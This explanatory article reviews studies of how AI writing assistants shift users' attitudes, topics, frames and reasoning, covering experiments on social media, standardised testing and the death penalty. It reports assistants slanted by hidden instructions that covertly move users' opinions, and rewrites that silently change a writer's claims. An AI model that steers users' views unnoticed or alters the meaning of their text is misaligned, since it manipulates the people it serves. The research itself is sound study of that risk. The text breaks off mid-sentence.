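# How AI writing assistants influence their users' framing, reasoning and cultural perspective

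## What writing assistants do and what counts as influence

An AI writing assistant is software built on a language model that suggests, rewrites or drafts text for a person, who then uses that text as their own. Examples include ChatGPT when somebody asks it to tidy up a cover letter, the grey text that appears ahead of the cursor in an email program, and Grammarly, which corrects and rephrases what people type. More than a billion people now use software that can do this. Researchers have begun to ask whether it changes writers' opinions, changes what they write about, or makes them sound like one another.

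### Language models

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. To write, it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Social media is good for society because it", a model might give "connects" or "allows" a high probability and "tastes" a very low one.

The odds come from training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it further on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, the model learns to produce answers that human or automated raters prefer. Many developers now also train the model on problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and code.

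When an assistant suggests one ending for a sentence about social media, it passes over other reasonable endings. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about supposedly neutral assistants. Even an assistant that avoids politics has to suggest some example or argument.

### Suggestions, rewrites and drafts

An inline suggestion is a proposed continuation shown at the cursor while the person writes. In the editor Bhat and colleagues used, the software waited for a pause in typing, usually about two seconds, then displayed text that the writer could accept, change or ignore. They describe inline suggestions as the most common way AI suggestions enter people's writing today, because email programs and word processors have them built in. Older systems offered one to three words at a time. Their designers mostly avoided anything longer, since long suggestions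 take time to read, and some studies found that even word prediction could make people write worse.

A rewrite is a new version of something the person has already written. The request may be as narrow as "fix the grammar" or as loose as "make this better". For a full draft, the person describes what they want and the assistant writes the whole text.

People mix these freely. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 55 people a chatbot alongside an essay task and let them use it however they liked. Some asked for ideas. Others wrote a first paragraph and had the model finish the essay, pasted in their own text for it to expand or review, or asked for the entire essay. Twelve refused to have it generate their essay.

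The timing of an assistant's contribution probably matters as much as its length. Someone who asks for a rewrite has already committed to some claims, and anyone can check the new version against the old one. But an inline suggestion may appear before the writer has decided how to end the sentence, in which case there is no original to compare it with.

### How many people use them

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, up from more than 900 million in February, as Faisal (2026) reported in early December in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of message logs, found that writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of use, according to a summary by the United Nations University, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. That is still roughly 600 million messages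 a day. At least at work, people ask ChatGPT to revise text more often than to draft it. Writing made up 40% of work messages, and about two-thirds of those asked for changes to existing text, according to a summary of the same study by Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard.

These numbers are only a rough measure of AI writing assistance. The writing category includes translating and summarising, which often means working on somebody else's text. A count of ChatGPT messages also misses the inline suggestions that people accept in an email program or a word processor.

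Personal agents, programs that carry out tasks across a person's accounts, including writing and sending messages, also reached the public in 2026. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 tier on 2 December. Dots can send emails if the user gives them access, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. People in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, by 21 October, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, though this figure doesn't show how many people use it regularly. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users choose whether Muse can send email or only read it, and it checks with them before sending.

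At that approval step, the sender reads the message instead of writing it. They will probably catch a wrong date, but it is less clear that they would notice a sentence that is warmer or vaguer than the one they would have written. Researchers have had little time to find out because the agents are so new.

### Five things that can change

"Influence" here covers several effects, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose Nadia is writing a short essay on whether social media is good for society. Without an assistant, she would say that it does more good than harm, because it keeps families in touch across borders and helped her street organise after a flood. She would also admit that it makes teenagers sleep less.

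**Attitude.** An attitude shift is a change in the view a person reports after writing. Suppose the assistant keeps suggesting arguments against social media, and Nadia rejects them all and submits the essay she would have written anyway. But after reading a dozen criticisms, she rates social media's effect on society as 3 on a questionnaire's scale of 1 to 5, when she would otherwise have chosen 4. Reading her essay would not reveal this shift, because the assistant didn't change what she wrote.

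**Topics and frames.** Framing means selecting and wording material in ways that make some aspects of an issue stand out, whatever stance the writer takes. This time, Nadia types "Social media is good because" and the assistant suggests a continuation about small shops finding customers. She agrees with it, so she writes about commerce instead of families or the flood. She is still as favourable to social media as before and believes what she wrote, but her readers come away thinking about commerce.

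The **meaning** of a text has changed when it no longer makes the claims the writer intended. Nadia now writes the whole essay herself and asks the assistant to correct the grammar. Her sentence "It does more good than harm, even if teenagers lose sleep" comes back as "It offers clear benefits but also presents challenges, including lost sleep among teenagers." The topics are still hers and her opinion hasn't changed, but her claim that the good outweighs the harm is gone. If she only skims the essay before sending it, she will have put her name to a position she doesn't hold.

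An assistant influences a writer's **reasoning** when it changes how the writer gets from the question to the answer. Nadia asks for reasons in favour of social media, and for one drawback, before she has thought of any. The assistant happens to list family ties, help after disasters and lost sleep, so her finished essay makes the same claims as the one she would have written alone. But she hasn't searched her memory, thrown out a weak argument or noticed the problem with sleep for herself. The difference might only show the next day, when a friend raises an objection she can't answer.

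Homogenisation means that texts by different people become more similar, so it can be detected only by comparing many texts. Suppose a thousand writers use an assistant only to polish their phrasing. Every essay keeps its stance, topics and argument, but several hundred now open with a line about "today's interconnected world" because the assistant tends to begin that way. An assistant can also change every essay without making the essays more alike. If its suggestions push half of the writers from family to commerce and the other half from commerce to family, every essay has a new topic, but the collection is about as varied as before.

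In real use, these changes often occur together. Bhat and colleagues found that writers frequently saw a suggestion before they had finished forming their own ideas and then built on it, which would change both their topics and their reasoning. The distinctions still matter because they affect which conclusions a study can support. An experiment might show that essays are more hostile to social media when the assistant is hostile to it, but researchers would have to ask the writers to learn whether they believe what they wrote.

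### Persuasion and editing

Chatbots can also be used to persuade people in open conversation. Researchers have tested this, in some cases with arguments tailored to the individual, and Bhat and colleagues, reviewing that work, describe the chatbots' results as remarkably good. A person in such a conversation can see that the chatbot is taking a position and can argue back, whereas an inline suggestion appears as the second half of the writer's own sentence. The writers in *Reactive Writers* did not notice the assistant's influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. These findings come from interviews with 19 people, so they are better evidence of how the influence can feel than of how often it happens.

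The line between being persuaded by a chatbot and using one as a writing assistant is not sharp. Both apply to someone who asks ChatGPT for the case against social media, finds it convincing and then has it draft the essay.

Human editors also change other people's texts, and sometimes they change the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues point to the copyeditor's norm of making small, targeted corrections that preserve the author's voice. But they compare the models' revisions with those of 86 university students who had revised their own essays after expert feedback. Unlike a hired editor, a student revising her own essay doesn't have to guess or ask what the writer meant.

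The larger difference is probably scale. An editor who favors balanced conclusions will introduce them into the few dozen manuscripts she edits in a year, while a popular model with the same tendency can introduce them into the writing of hundreds of millions of people, most of whom will never see each other's drafts.

### Reading the experiments

People who choose to write with AI differ from people who don't. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore mix the assistant's effect with existing differences between the two groups. Researchers usually address this by assigning the assistant at random, so that the groups start out alike on average. The people who write without it form the control group, and their essays show how participants write without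 the assistant's influence. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 45 people wrote without a model and 55 had access to one, all on the question "Does money lead to happiness?"

Randomisation rules out self-selection only when comparing the randomly assigned groups. Within the group of 55, people chose how much to use the model. The researchers classed the 28 who generated less than 40% of their text with it as light users, and the rest as heavy users. If heavy users write more neutral essays than the control group, the model may be the cause, but people with no strong opinion about money may also have been the most willing to let it write for them.

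Some experiments compare two assistants with opposite slants. Bhat and colleagues, for example, randomly gave each interviewee an assistant that either favoured or criticised social media. A gap between two such groups shows that the slant makes a difference, but without a control group it cannot show how far either group moved. Bhat and colleagues also made the slant stronger than an everyday assistant's usually is, so that its effects would be easier to see.

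Small groups differ somewhat by chance. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when a difference at least that large would rarely appear (by convention, less than 5% of the time) if the assistant had no effect. A statistically significant difference can still be tiny.

When judging the size of an effect, it helps to check whether a percentage is relative or absolute. If 20 in every 100 unassisted essays stay neutral and 34 in every 100 assisted essays do, the absolute change is 14 percentage points, but the relative change is 70%, because 14 is 70% of 20. If only 2 in every 100 unassisted essays were neutral, the same 70% increase would add little more than one essay per 100. Abdulhai and colleagues describe their main result as a "nearly 70% increase" in neutral essays in their abstract, and as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays" in their introduction. A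 reader could take the second wording to mean that 70 in every 100 essays no longer took a position, which would be a far bigger effect. Readers need the share of neutral essays in each group to tell which interpretation is right.

To compare many texts at once, researchers often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a separate model, that represents a text so that texts with similar content lie close together. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to see how far, and in which direction, each essay moved between its first draft and its revision. The usual score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

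cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The score is that sum divided by the product of the two lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but these examples use two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. The score is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles.

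The score reflects subject matter better than opinion. "Social media is good for society" and "Social media is bad for society" will usually score as very similar, because they share a topic and differ by only one word. Two essays can therefore score as nearly identical while arguing opposite sides.

Finally, most experiments on writing assistants used older models, ranging from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to GPT-4o, from 2024. Bhat and colleagues used a GPT-3-based model. Participants in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, although the same team ran its revision tests on newer models, including GPT-5 mini. All of these models are well behind what people use in December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, as Forlini notes.

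It is hard to say whether newer models influence users more or less than older ones. A newer model probably follows an instruction like "only fix the grammar" more closely, which would reduce changes in meaning. It probably also writes suggestions that people accept more readily, which could increase changes in topics and attitudes. The older results are decent evidence that an effect exists, but much weaker evidence of its current size.

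## Whether writers come to share the assistant's view

People often write things they don't believe. A lawyer argues for a client, and a tired employee accepts a suggested sentence because it is close enough. So when an assistant pushes an essay towards one side, researchers can't tell from the essay alone whether the writer's attitude has changed, and they have to ask the writer.

Asking writers for their opinions also has limits, because someone who has just written five sentences against social media may answer the next question to match, without any lasting change of mind. In the main experiments on writing assistants, participants answered questions soon after the writing task, so the results measure something between a passing answer and a settled conviction.

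### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others saw inline suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set to favour social media for 508 people and to criticise it for 491. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the editor requested a continuation and showed it letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word, ignore it or ask for another.

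The posts changed a lot. A separate group of 500 people marked each sentence as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. The control group, who wrote unaided, called it good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical one were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These ratios come from a logistic regression, which normally gives ratios of odds, not of percentages. If so, favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44% and critical ones from 38% to about 55%, well short of doubling.

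Jakesch and colleagues also scored each post by averaging its sentences' ratings on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good). Each assistant moved the average score by about 0.29, an effect size of *d* = 0.5, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a random writer with the favourable assistant would produce a more favourable post than a random unaided writer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

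Convenience explains some of this effect. Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so they had a reason to save time by accepting the model's suggestions. Those who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38 on the scale, while those who took four to six minutes differed by 0.20. The authors conclude that convenience added to the effect but can't explain all of it. That seems right, although participants chose their own pace, and the slower writers may have cared more about the subject. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words from the model, and took only 11.5% entirely from it.

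In the survey that followed, 35% of the unaided writers said social media is good for society overall, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. In the random-pair comparison, 0.22 corresponds to 56%, where no effect would give 50%. By this measure, attitudes moved less than half as far as the writing did. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because one survey question is a less precise measure than an average over several sentences, and less precise measures give smaller values of *d*. Even so, anyone who had judged the writers' opinions from their posts would probably have overestimated how much the assistant had changed those opinions.

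The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, since stating a view beforehand might have committed people to it. The assistant had shifted those answers as well, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

Few participants noticed a slant. Of those whose views matched the model's, 10% said that its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought that the model had affected their thinking or argument. The answers about balance are hard to interpret because "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments. A person could find every suggestion reasonable, notice that they all took the same side, and still tick "agree".

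### The 2026 experiments

In March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in *Science Advances*. The team, which included four of the same researchers, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read the model's arguments as a list, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to hide the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written unaided (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete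 suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

On that scale, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the writers moved one step and the rest didn't move, or that a few went from no to yes. Either way, most writers can't have changed their answers that much.

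In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. For example, if someone began with "In my view", the assistant might continue that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment. This time the researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier, so they could track how each person's opinion changed instead of relying on memory. Writers who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

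Each design makes up for a weakness in the other. In the testing experiment, the assistant only argued for tests, so using any assistant, whatever its slant, might have made people more favorable to them. But the 2023 experiment had already shown that opposite slants push opinion in opposite directions. It did not record participants' earlier opinions, which the second 2026 experiment did.

Again, few people were aware of the assistant's influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and Dolan reports that most denied it had influenced them.

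### Why the warnings failed

The researchers expected a warning to help because similar warnings have helped against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," said co-author Mor Naaman, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

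A warning did work in a different setting. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans converse with a model meant to change their minds about a political question. Without a warning, people's views moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale. A short notice that a prompt can make a language model persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively, cut this movement by about 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

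The difference may come from the task. People who expect a chatbot to persuade them can prepare to resist before reading each message, whereas people writing with inline suggestions are busy judging whether the words fit the sentence.

The wording of the warnings may also matter. Science News describes one of the failed warnings as similar to ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes. People who read such a notice are told to check facts, but are given no reason to suspect that somebody is steering them. The warnings may also have had a small effect that the study missed. Its 1,097 participants were split among a control group, a warned group, a debriefed group and presumably an unwarned one, so it could easily have failed to detect a warning that reduced the shift by a quarter. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the warnings made no dent, but also that they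 "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, which is the safer description.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would need to appear beside the suggestions while people are writing. Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. Nobody seems to have tested whether this counters attitude shifts, but it gives the writer something to compare the suggestion against.

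### Three explanations

Psychologists knew long before language models that getting people to write for one side can change what they think. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible reasons, which an example helps distinguish. Suppose Nadia, who likes social media, uses several of the assistant's suggestions about lonely teenagers in her essay, making it more critical than she had planned.

**Cognitive dissonance** is the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. Nadia notices that her essay doesn't fit her opinion, and her opinion is the easiest thing left to change. If dissonance explains why writers change their views, they should shift most when the essay contradicts their earlier view and they feel they wrote it freely. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), a study of whether GPT-4o shows a similar pattern, describes this dependence on choice as a characteristic finding of research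 on humans. Inline suggestions fit the theory well because nobody forces a writer to accept one, and the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt fully in control.

**Self-perception** theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, explains a change of opinion without assuming discomfort. On this account, Nadia never had a firm opinion. When she answers the survey, she infers one from her behaviour, much as a stranger would. She wrote a critical essay, so she concludes that she must be fairly critical. People with weak or unformed opinions should then shift most. Writers who attribute the text to the machine should shift little, because they would not treat the essay as evidence of their own views.

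The third explanation is **biased scanning**. Nadia has spent several minutes looking at arguments against social media, so those arguments come to mind first when she answers the survey. This doesn't depend on who wrote the essay, so reading the arguments should shift her view about as much as writing with them. The effect should fade as other considerations come back to her.

The group that read a list provided the best test of biased scanning, and the assistant shifted attitudes more than the list did. According to the preprint's abstract, this suggests that the influence came partly from people putting biased viewpoints into their own writing. The published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, concludes only that easier access to biased information doesn't fully explain the shift.

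The caution is justified, because the list and the assistant differed in more than authorship. People saw the list once, before they began writing, while the assistant kept offering suggestions that fit the sentence in progress, just when the writer was looking for something to say. That could make one side's arguments far more memorable than a list does, which would be biased scanning after all. But interaction doesn't always change opinions more than reading does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who discussed an issue with a chatbot changed their opinions by only 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than people who read static statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

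Roughly 30% of the assisted writers in the testing experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that they shifted too. This doesn't single out biased scanning as the cause, even though these writers had no machine-written words to justify or learn from, because a writer can reject a suggestion and still use its idea. Bhat and colleagues traced topics through the logs of 1,291 co-writing sessions and found that the topics people saw in suggestions tended to turn up in their essays, even after allowing for the text they had accepted. The people who accepted nothing may therefore have written slanted essays in their own words, in which case all three explanations would still apply to them.

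Jakesch and colleagues found that participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, with no gradual build-up. They argue that a writer won over by good arguments would have changed step by step. This is weak evidence because the suggestions were slanted from the first pause, so the text would have leaned early whatever the writer was thinking. The survey also measured attitudes only at the end.

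Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to identify a single mechanism. An experiment that could do so might vary how free people feel to reject suggestions, or let some of them read the suggestions but not insert them. If self-perception turns out to be responsible, marking the assistant's words in a different colour might reduce the effect, but this would do little if the cause is biased scanning.

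### A test by another team

The closest independent test is *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan. Participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives after an imagined event, with inline suggestions from a language model. In one experiment, 1,007 people were assigned either to a control group or to imagine waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894 people, the event was a cyberattack that had disabled satellites. The control groups used the same software, but some wrote about meeting a celebrity and the rest about sounds turning into colours. They are a better comparison than people writing unaided, because they also had the experience of writing with AI.

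Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations over the control group, a large effect, while support for science funding rose by 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people already had settled opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite protection in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. The researchers also changed the attitude questions between the two experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

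Participants in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues moved towards the assistant's view across the topics, according to Scientific American. The topics included the death penalty, on which opinions should be harder to shift if settled opinions resist this kind of influence. The shift may still have been smaller for the death penalty than for, say, genetically modified organisms, and an average over the four topics would hide that difference.

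In the Michigan experiments, people's attitudes were not related to how much AI text they accepted or how much control they felt over the story. The second result counts slightly against cognitive dissonance as an explanation, though feeling in control of a story isn't the same as feeling that one chose to take a side. Both results are correlations within the group that used the software, so they can't rule much out.

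None of these experiments is a direct replication. The participants knew the general scenario in advance and wrote fiction about themselves, not an opinion. The software also built each opening scene from personal details they had supplied, and the experiments tested all of these elements together. Still, the experiments show that a short session of writing with AI can change attitudes a lot on one subject and barely at all on another.

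### From the laboratory to everyday use

In a 2023 study, Jakesch and colleagues deliberately biased a GPT-3 writing assistant toward one side of an argument. They first placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, but when a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions followed the writer's view. They then added a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the full-sentence suggestions took the intended side.

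An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so it may often follow the writer's lead. If it does, it could affect attitudes mainly by making people surer of what they already think, which these experiments weren't designed to detect.

The researchers accept that most deployed models will be less one-sided than theirs, but reply that their participants used the assistant only once, whereas millions of real users return to the same model repeatedly. This is a fair point about scale, but it assumes that small influences add up. They might, or people might get used to them, and no one has run the long experiment needed to find out. The evidence applies more directly to a company or government that deliberately slants an assistant, which Naaman considers "a very plausible scenario".

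Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about the study's purpose, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, and the 2026 experiments hid the key question among others. These measures address guessing fairly well, but they don't rule out that people simply wanted their survey answer to agree with the essay they had just handed in, which they could do without guessing the study's purpose.

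The claim that suggestions influence even people who reject them needs more care, because participants chose whether to accept them. In 2023, writers who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened in the testing experiment, the people who accepted nothing included more opponents of testing, and comparing them with the whole control group would understate the assistant's effect. But they may also have included supporters who had plenty to say without help, which would tend to make the comparison overstate the effect. It would help to compare them with unaided writers who started with the same opinion, which the second experiment's earlier survey makes possible. Williams-Ceci's wording is also weaker than some of the headlines. She told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could describe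 an average over everyone, and that mere exposure "may be enough".

The largest gap in the evidence is how long the shift lasts. The second 2026 experiment measured participants' opinions weeks before they wrote, but not weeks afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues called the change in their participants "likely transient" when they assessed the harm their study might have done.

Related research suggests that some of the shift in writers' views could last. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), 68% of the people who wrote from their opponents' perspective had moved towards the other side or the middle immediately afterwards, and 46% still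 had at a later follow-up. That study's writing groups were small, though, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Both tasks also made people engage openly with the opposing case, which may have a more lasting effect than suggestions they only half notice.

Naaman told Science News that swinging an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. For that to happen, the shift in opinion would have to last until polling day and change people's votes as well as their survey answers, and the experiments measured neither.

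## How suggestions set the topics and frames of a text

A study that scores only which side an essay takes would miss much of what a suggestion can change. For example, it would give the same score to two essays arguing that social media harms society, even if one blamed the companies that run it and the other blamed the parents who allow it.

### Stance, topic and frame

*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three senses in which researchers use the word "frame". A cognitive frame is general knowledge that people use to interpret a situation, such as what usually happens at a child's birthday party. A semantic frame is the knowledge that a word calls up, such as the knowledge of marriage that people need to make sense of "honeymoon". A communicative frame is the content or structure of a message that conveys a particular viewpoint. Communicative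 frames matter most here because a suggestion can put one directly into the text.

Flusberg and colleagues quote the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that framing "essentially involves selection and salience". What the writer selects and emphasises favours a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Flusberg and colleagues add that people often frame a message without meaning to.

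Suppose two essays argue that social media is bad for society because it keeps teenagers awake. The first blames engineers for making apps hard to put down, and calls for regulation. The second blames parents for letting phones into bedrooms, and calls for stricter rules at home. The essays share a stance and a topic (lost sleep), but their frames differ because they identify different causes and remedies. If the second essay had criticized social media for spreading fake news instead, its topic would have differed too.

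Topic choice and framing overlap, since choosing which aspects of an issue to discuss is the "selection" in Entman's definition of framing. Wording alone can also change a frame. In one experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, people read that boys and girls had scored equally well on maths tests. When the report opened by saying that girls do just as well as boys, readers tended to think boys were naturally better at maths. Swapping "girls" and "boys" reversed the effect, and "girls and boys do equally well" removed it. A writer who accepted the first wording from an assistant would probably see nothing wrong with it, since it is true and sounds supportive of girls.

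### Agenda-setting

Long before writing assistants, researchers found that the issues news organisations cover most tend to become the ones the public considers important, an effect they call agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen argued that the press is much better at influencing which issues people think about than at changing their opinions on them.

Bhat and colleagues argue that inline suggestions, like newspapers, influence which topics people consider. The people they studied could reject any idea they disagreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. The comparison with newspapers is useful, though it may understate the effect on other people. Unlike a newspaper reader, who can keep the day's topics to herself, a writer who takes a topic from an assistant passes it on under her own name, and her readers will assume that she thought of it.

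### From "what do I think?" to "do I agree?"

In traditional theories of composition, writers search their memory for something to say, put it into words and then evaluate what they have written. Bhat and colleagues conclude from their 19 interviews that inline suggestions often lead writers to evaluate a suggested idea before they have finished looking for their own. They call this "reactive writing" and divide it into three steps. One interviewee, P7, went through all three.

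A suggestion first draws the writer's attention. One participant, P7, had planned to write about how social media helps people with particular interests, such as philosophical debates or hobbies. As P7 started typing, the assistant began suggesting similar text. Another participant, a trained writer, was less positive about the experience: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

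The writer then decides whether to keep the suggestion by asking whether they agree with it, and writers agree with many sentences they would never have come up with. One participant, P7, accepted sentences that seemed "a little generic" because they didn't contradict the planned argument. Another, who shared the assistant's critical view of social media, said they would probably have given a different reason why it is harmful. Checking a finished sentence also took less work than thinking of one.

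Finally, the writer adapts the suggestion. P7 had accepted a line about social media connecting people from all over the world, felt that it needed support, and added some personal experience. P7 also weakened the claim "overall, social media is good for society" by deleting "overall", unsure whether the good outweighed the bad. But P7 had originally planned to write about people with niche interests, and was now explaining how social media connects the world.

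Suggestions sometimes set a writer's topic even when the writer rejected them. P5, who disliked social media, was given the assistant that favoured it and noticed the slant. Its suggestions made P5 want to argue against the points they raised. P12 also rejected a suggestion, then wrote about the same topic from the opposite side. Researchers measuring only stance would have concluded that the assistant had failed to influence these two participants, or had even backfired, although it had supplied the subject of their arguments. One participant avoided the suggestions by typing so fast that none appeared.

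The interviews took place right after the writing task, with a replay of the session on screen, so participants didn't have to rely on memory alone. But the interviewers' guide included questions such as what people had been planning to write instead, and someone with no plan might have made one up. The interviews are therefore better evidence that suggestions caught people's attention than that they displaced ideas the writers already had.

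### Topics in 1,291 sessions

To see whether the same thing happened on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analyzed the logs of the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. After removing incomplete sessions and outliers, they had 1,291 left, including 462 in which people wrote unaided.

People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of their time, finishing in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They had suggestions on screen for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that the unaided writers' pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions, so the assisted writers apparently spent at least 37 extra seconds reading and judging them. They probably spent some of that time waiting, because the editor revealed each suggestion letter by letter. An assistant that shows the whole sentence at once might save more time.

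The researchers then used a language model to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, and compared each topic's share of the suggestions with its share of the essays. If one topic's share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points larger than another's, its share of the essays was 6.4 points larger on average (a slope of 0.64).

"Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions, 13.6 points above the 5% average for the 20 topics. With its slope of 0.64, the line predicts that the topic will take up about 13.7% of the essays (5 + 0.64 × 13.6). It actually took up 14.5%. Text about addiction that people typed themselves came to 7.5%. If the 14.5% and 7.5% are both shares of the whole essay, about half of the text on this topic was in people's own words.

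A topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the essays. This fit is very close, but it is based on only 40 points, one for each combination of topic and assistant, and each point is an average over about 400 people. The relationship may be much weaker for individual writers.

Bhat and colleagues also found that individual writers' odds of writing about a topic were 3.97 times as high when they saw at least one suggestion on it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would mention privacy without a suggestion, for example, the odds are 0.25, and multiplying by 3.97 raises them to about 1, which means that 50% would mention it. Counting only text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to only 29%. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated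 with 4.4 more words about it, about two of which the writer had typed.

These figures measure topics, which are only part of framing. For example, both assistants suggested the topic "connection with friends and family". One writer might say that social media keeps old friendships alive and another that it replaces them, and both statements would count towards that topic. The claim that people keep a suggestion's frame when they reword it is based on the interviews.

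### Which way the influence runs

An assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. Somebody who writes "I can't put my phone down" will probably see suggestions about addiction, but would probably have written about it anyway. Suggestions and essays therefore influence each other, and the odds ratio of 3.97 must include some of the writer's influence on the assistant. The lower figure for self-typed text has the same problem, because it counts everything a person typed on the topic during the session, even before the suggestion appeared.

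Writers can steer even a deliberately slanted assistant. Jakesch and colleagues built one whose full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side 86% of the time, but this fell to 62% when it completed a sentence the writer had begun. People and models may also raise the same topics independently, since complaints about social media addiction are common.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal", but they assigned the assistants at random, which provides the stronger evidence in their data. People with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote unaided, while those with the favourable assistant gave more to global connections and to friends and family. The assistants must have caused at least most of that difference.

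But the assistants differed in stance, and stance affects topic. If an assistant nudges someone into criticising social media, that person needs harms to write about, and addiction is an obvious one. To test whether suggestions can change topics directly, researchers need topics that neither stance favours.

Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, ran an experiment of this kind. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves to possible guests on a site for renting out rooms. Each person had one of three assistants at random, built on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers had trained one to favour hobbies and interests, another work and education, and the third hospitality. People wrote more about whatever their assistant favoured:

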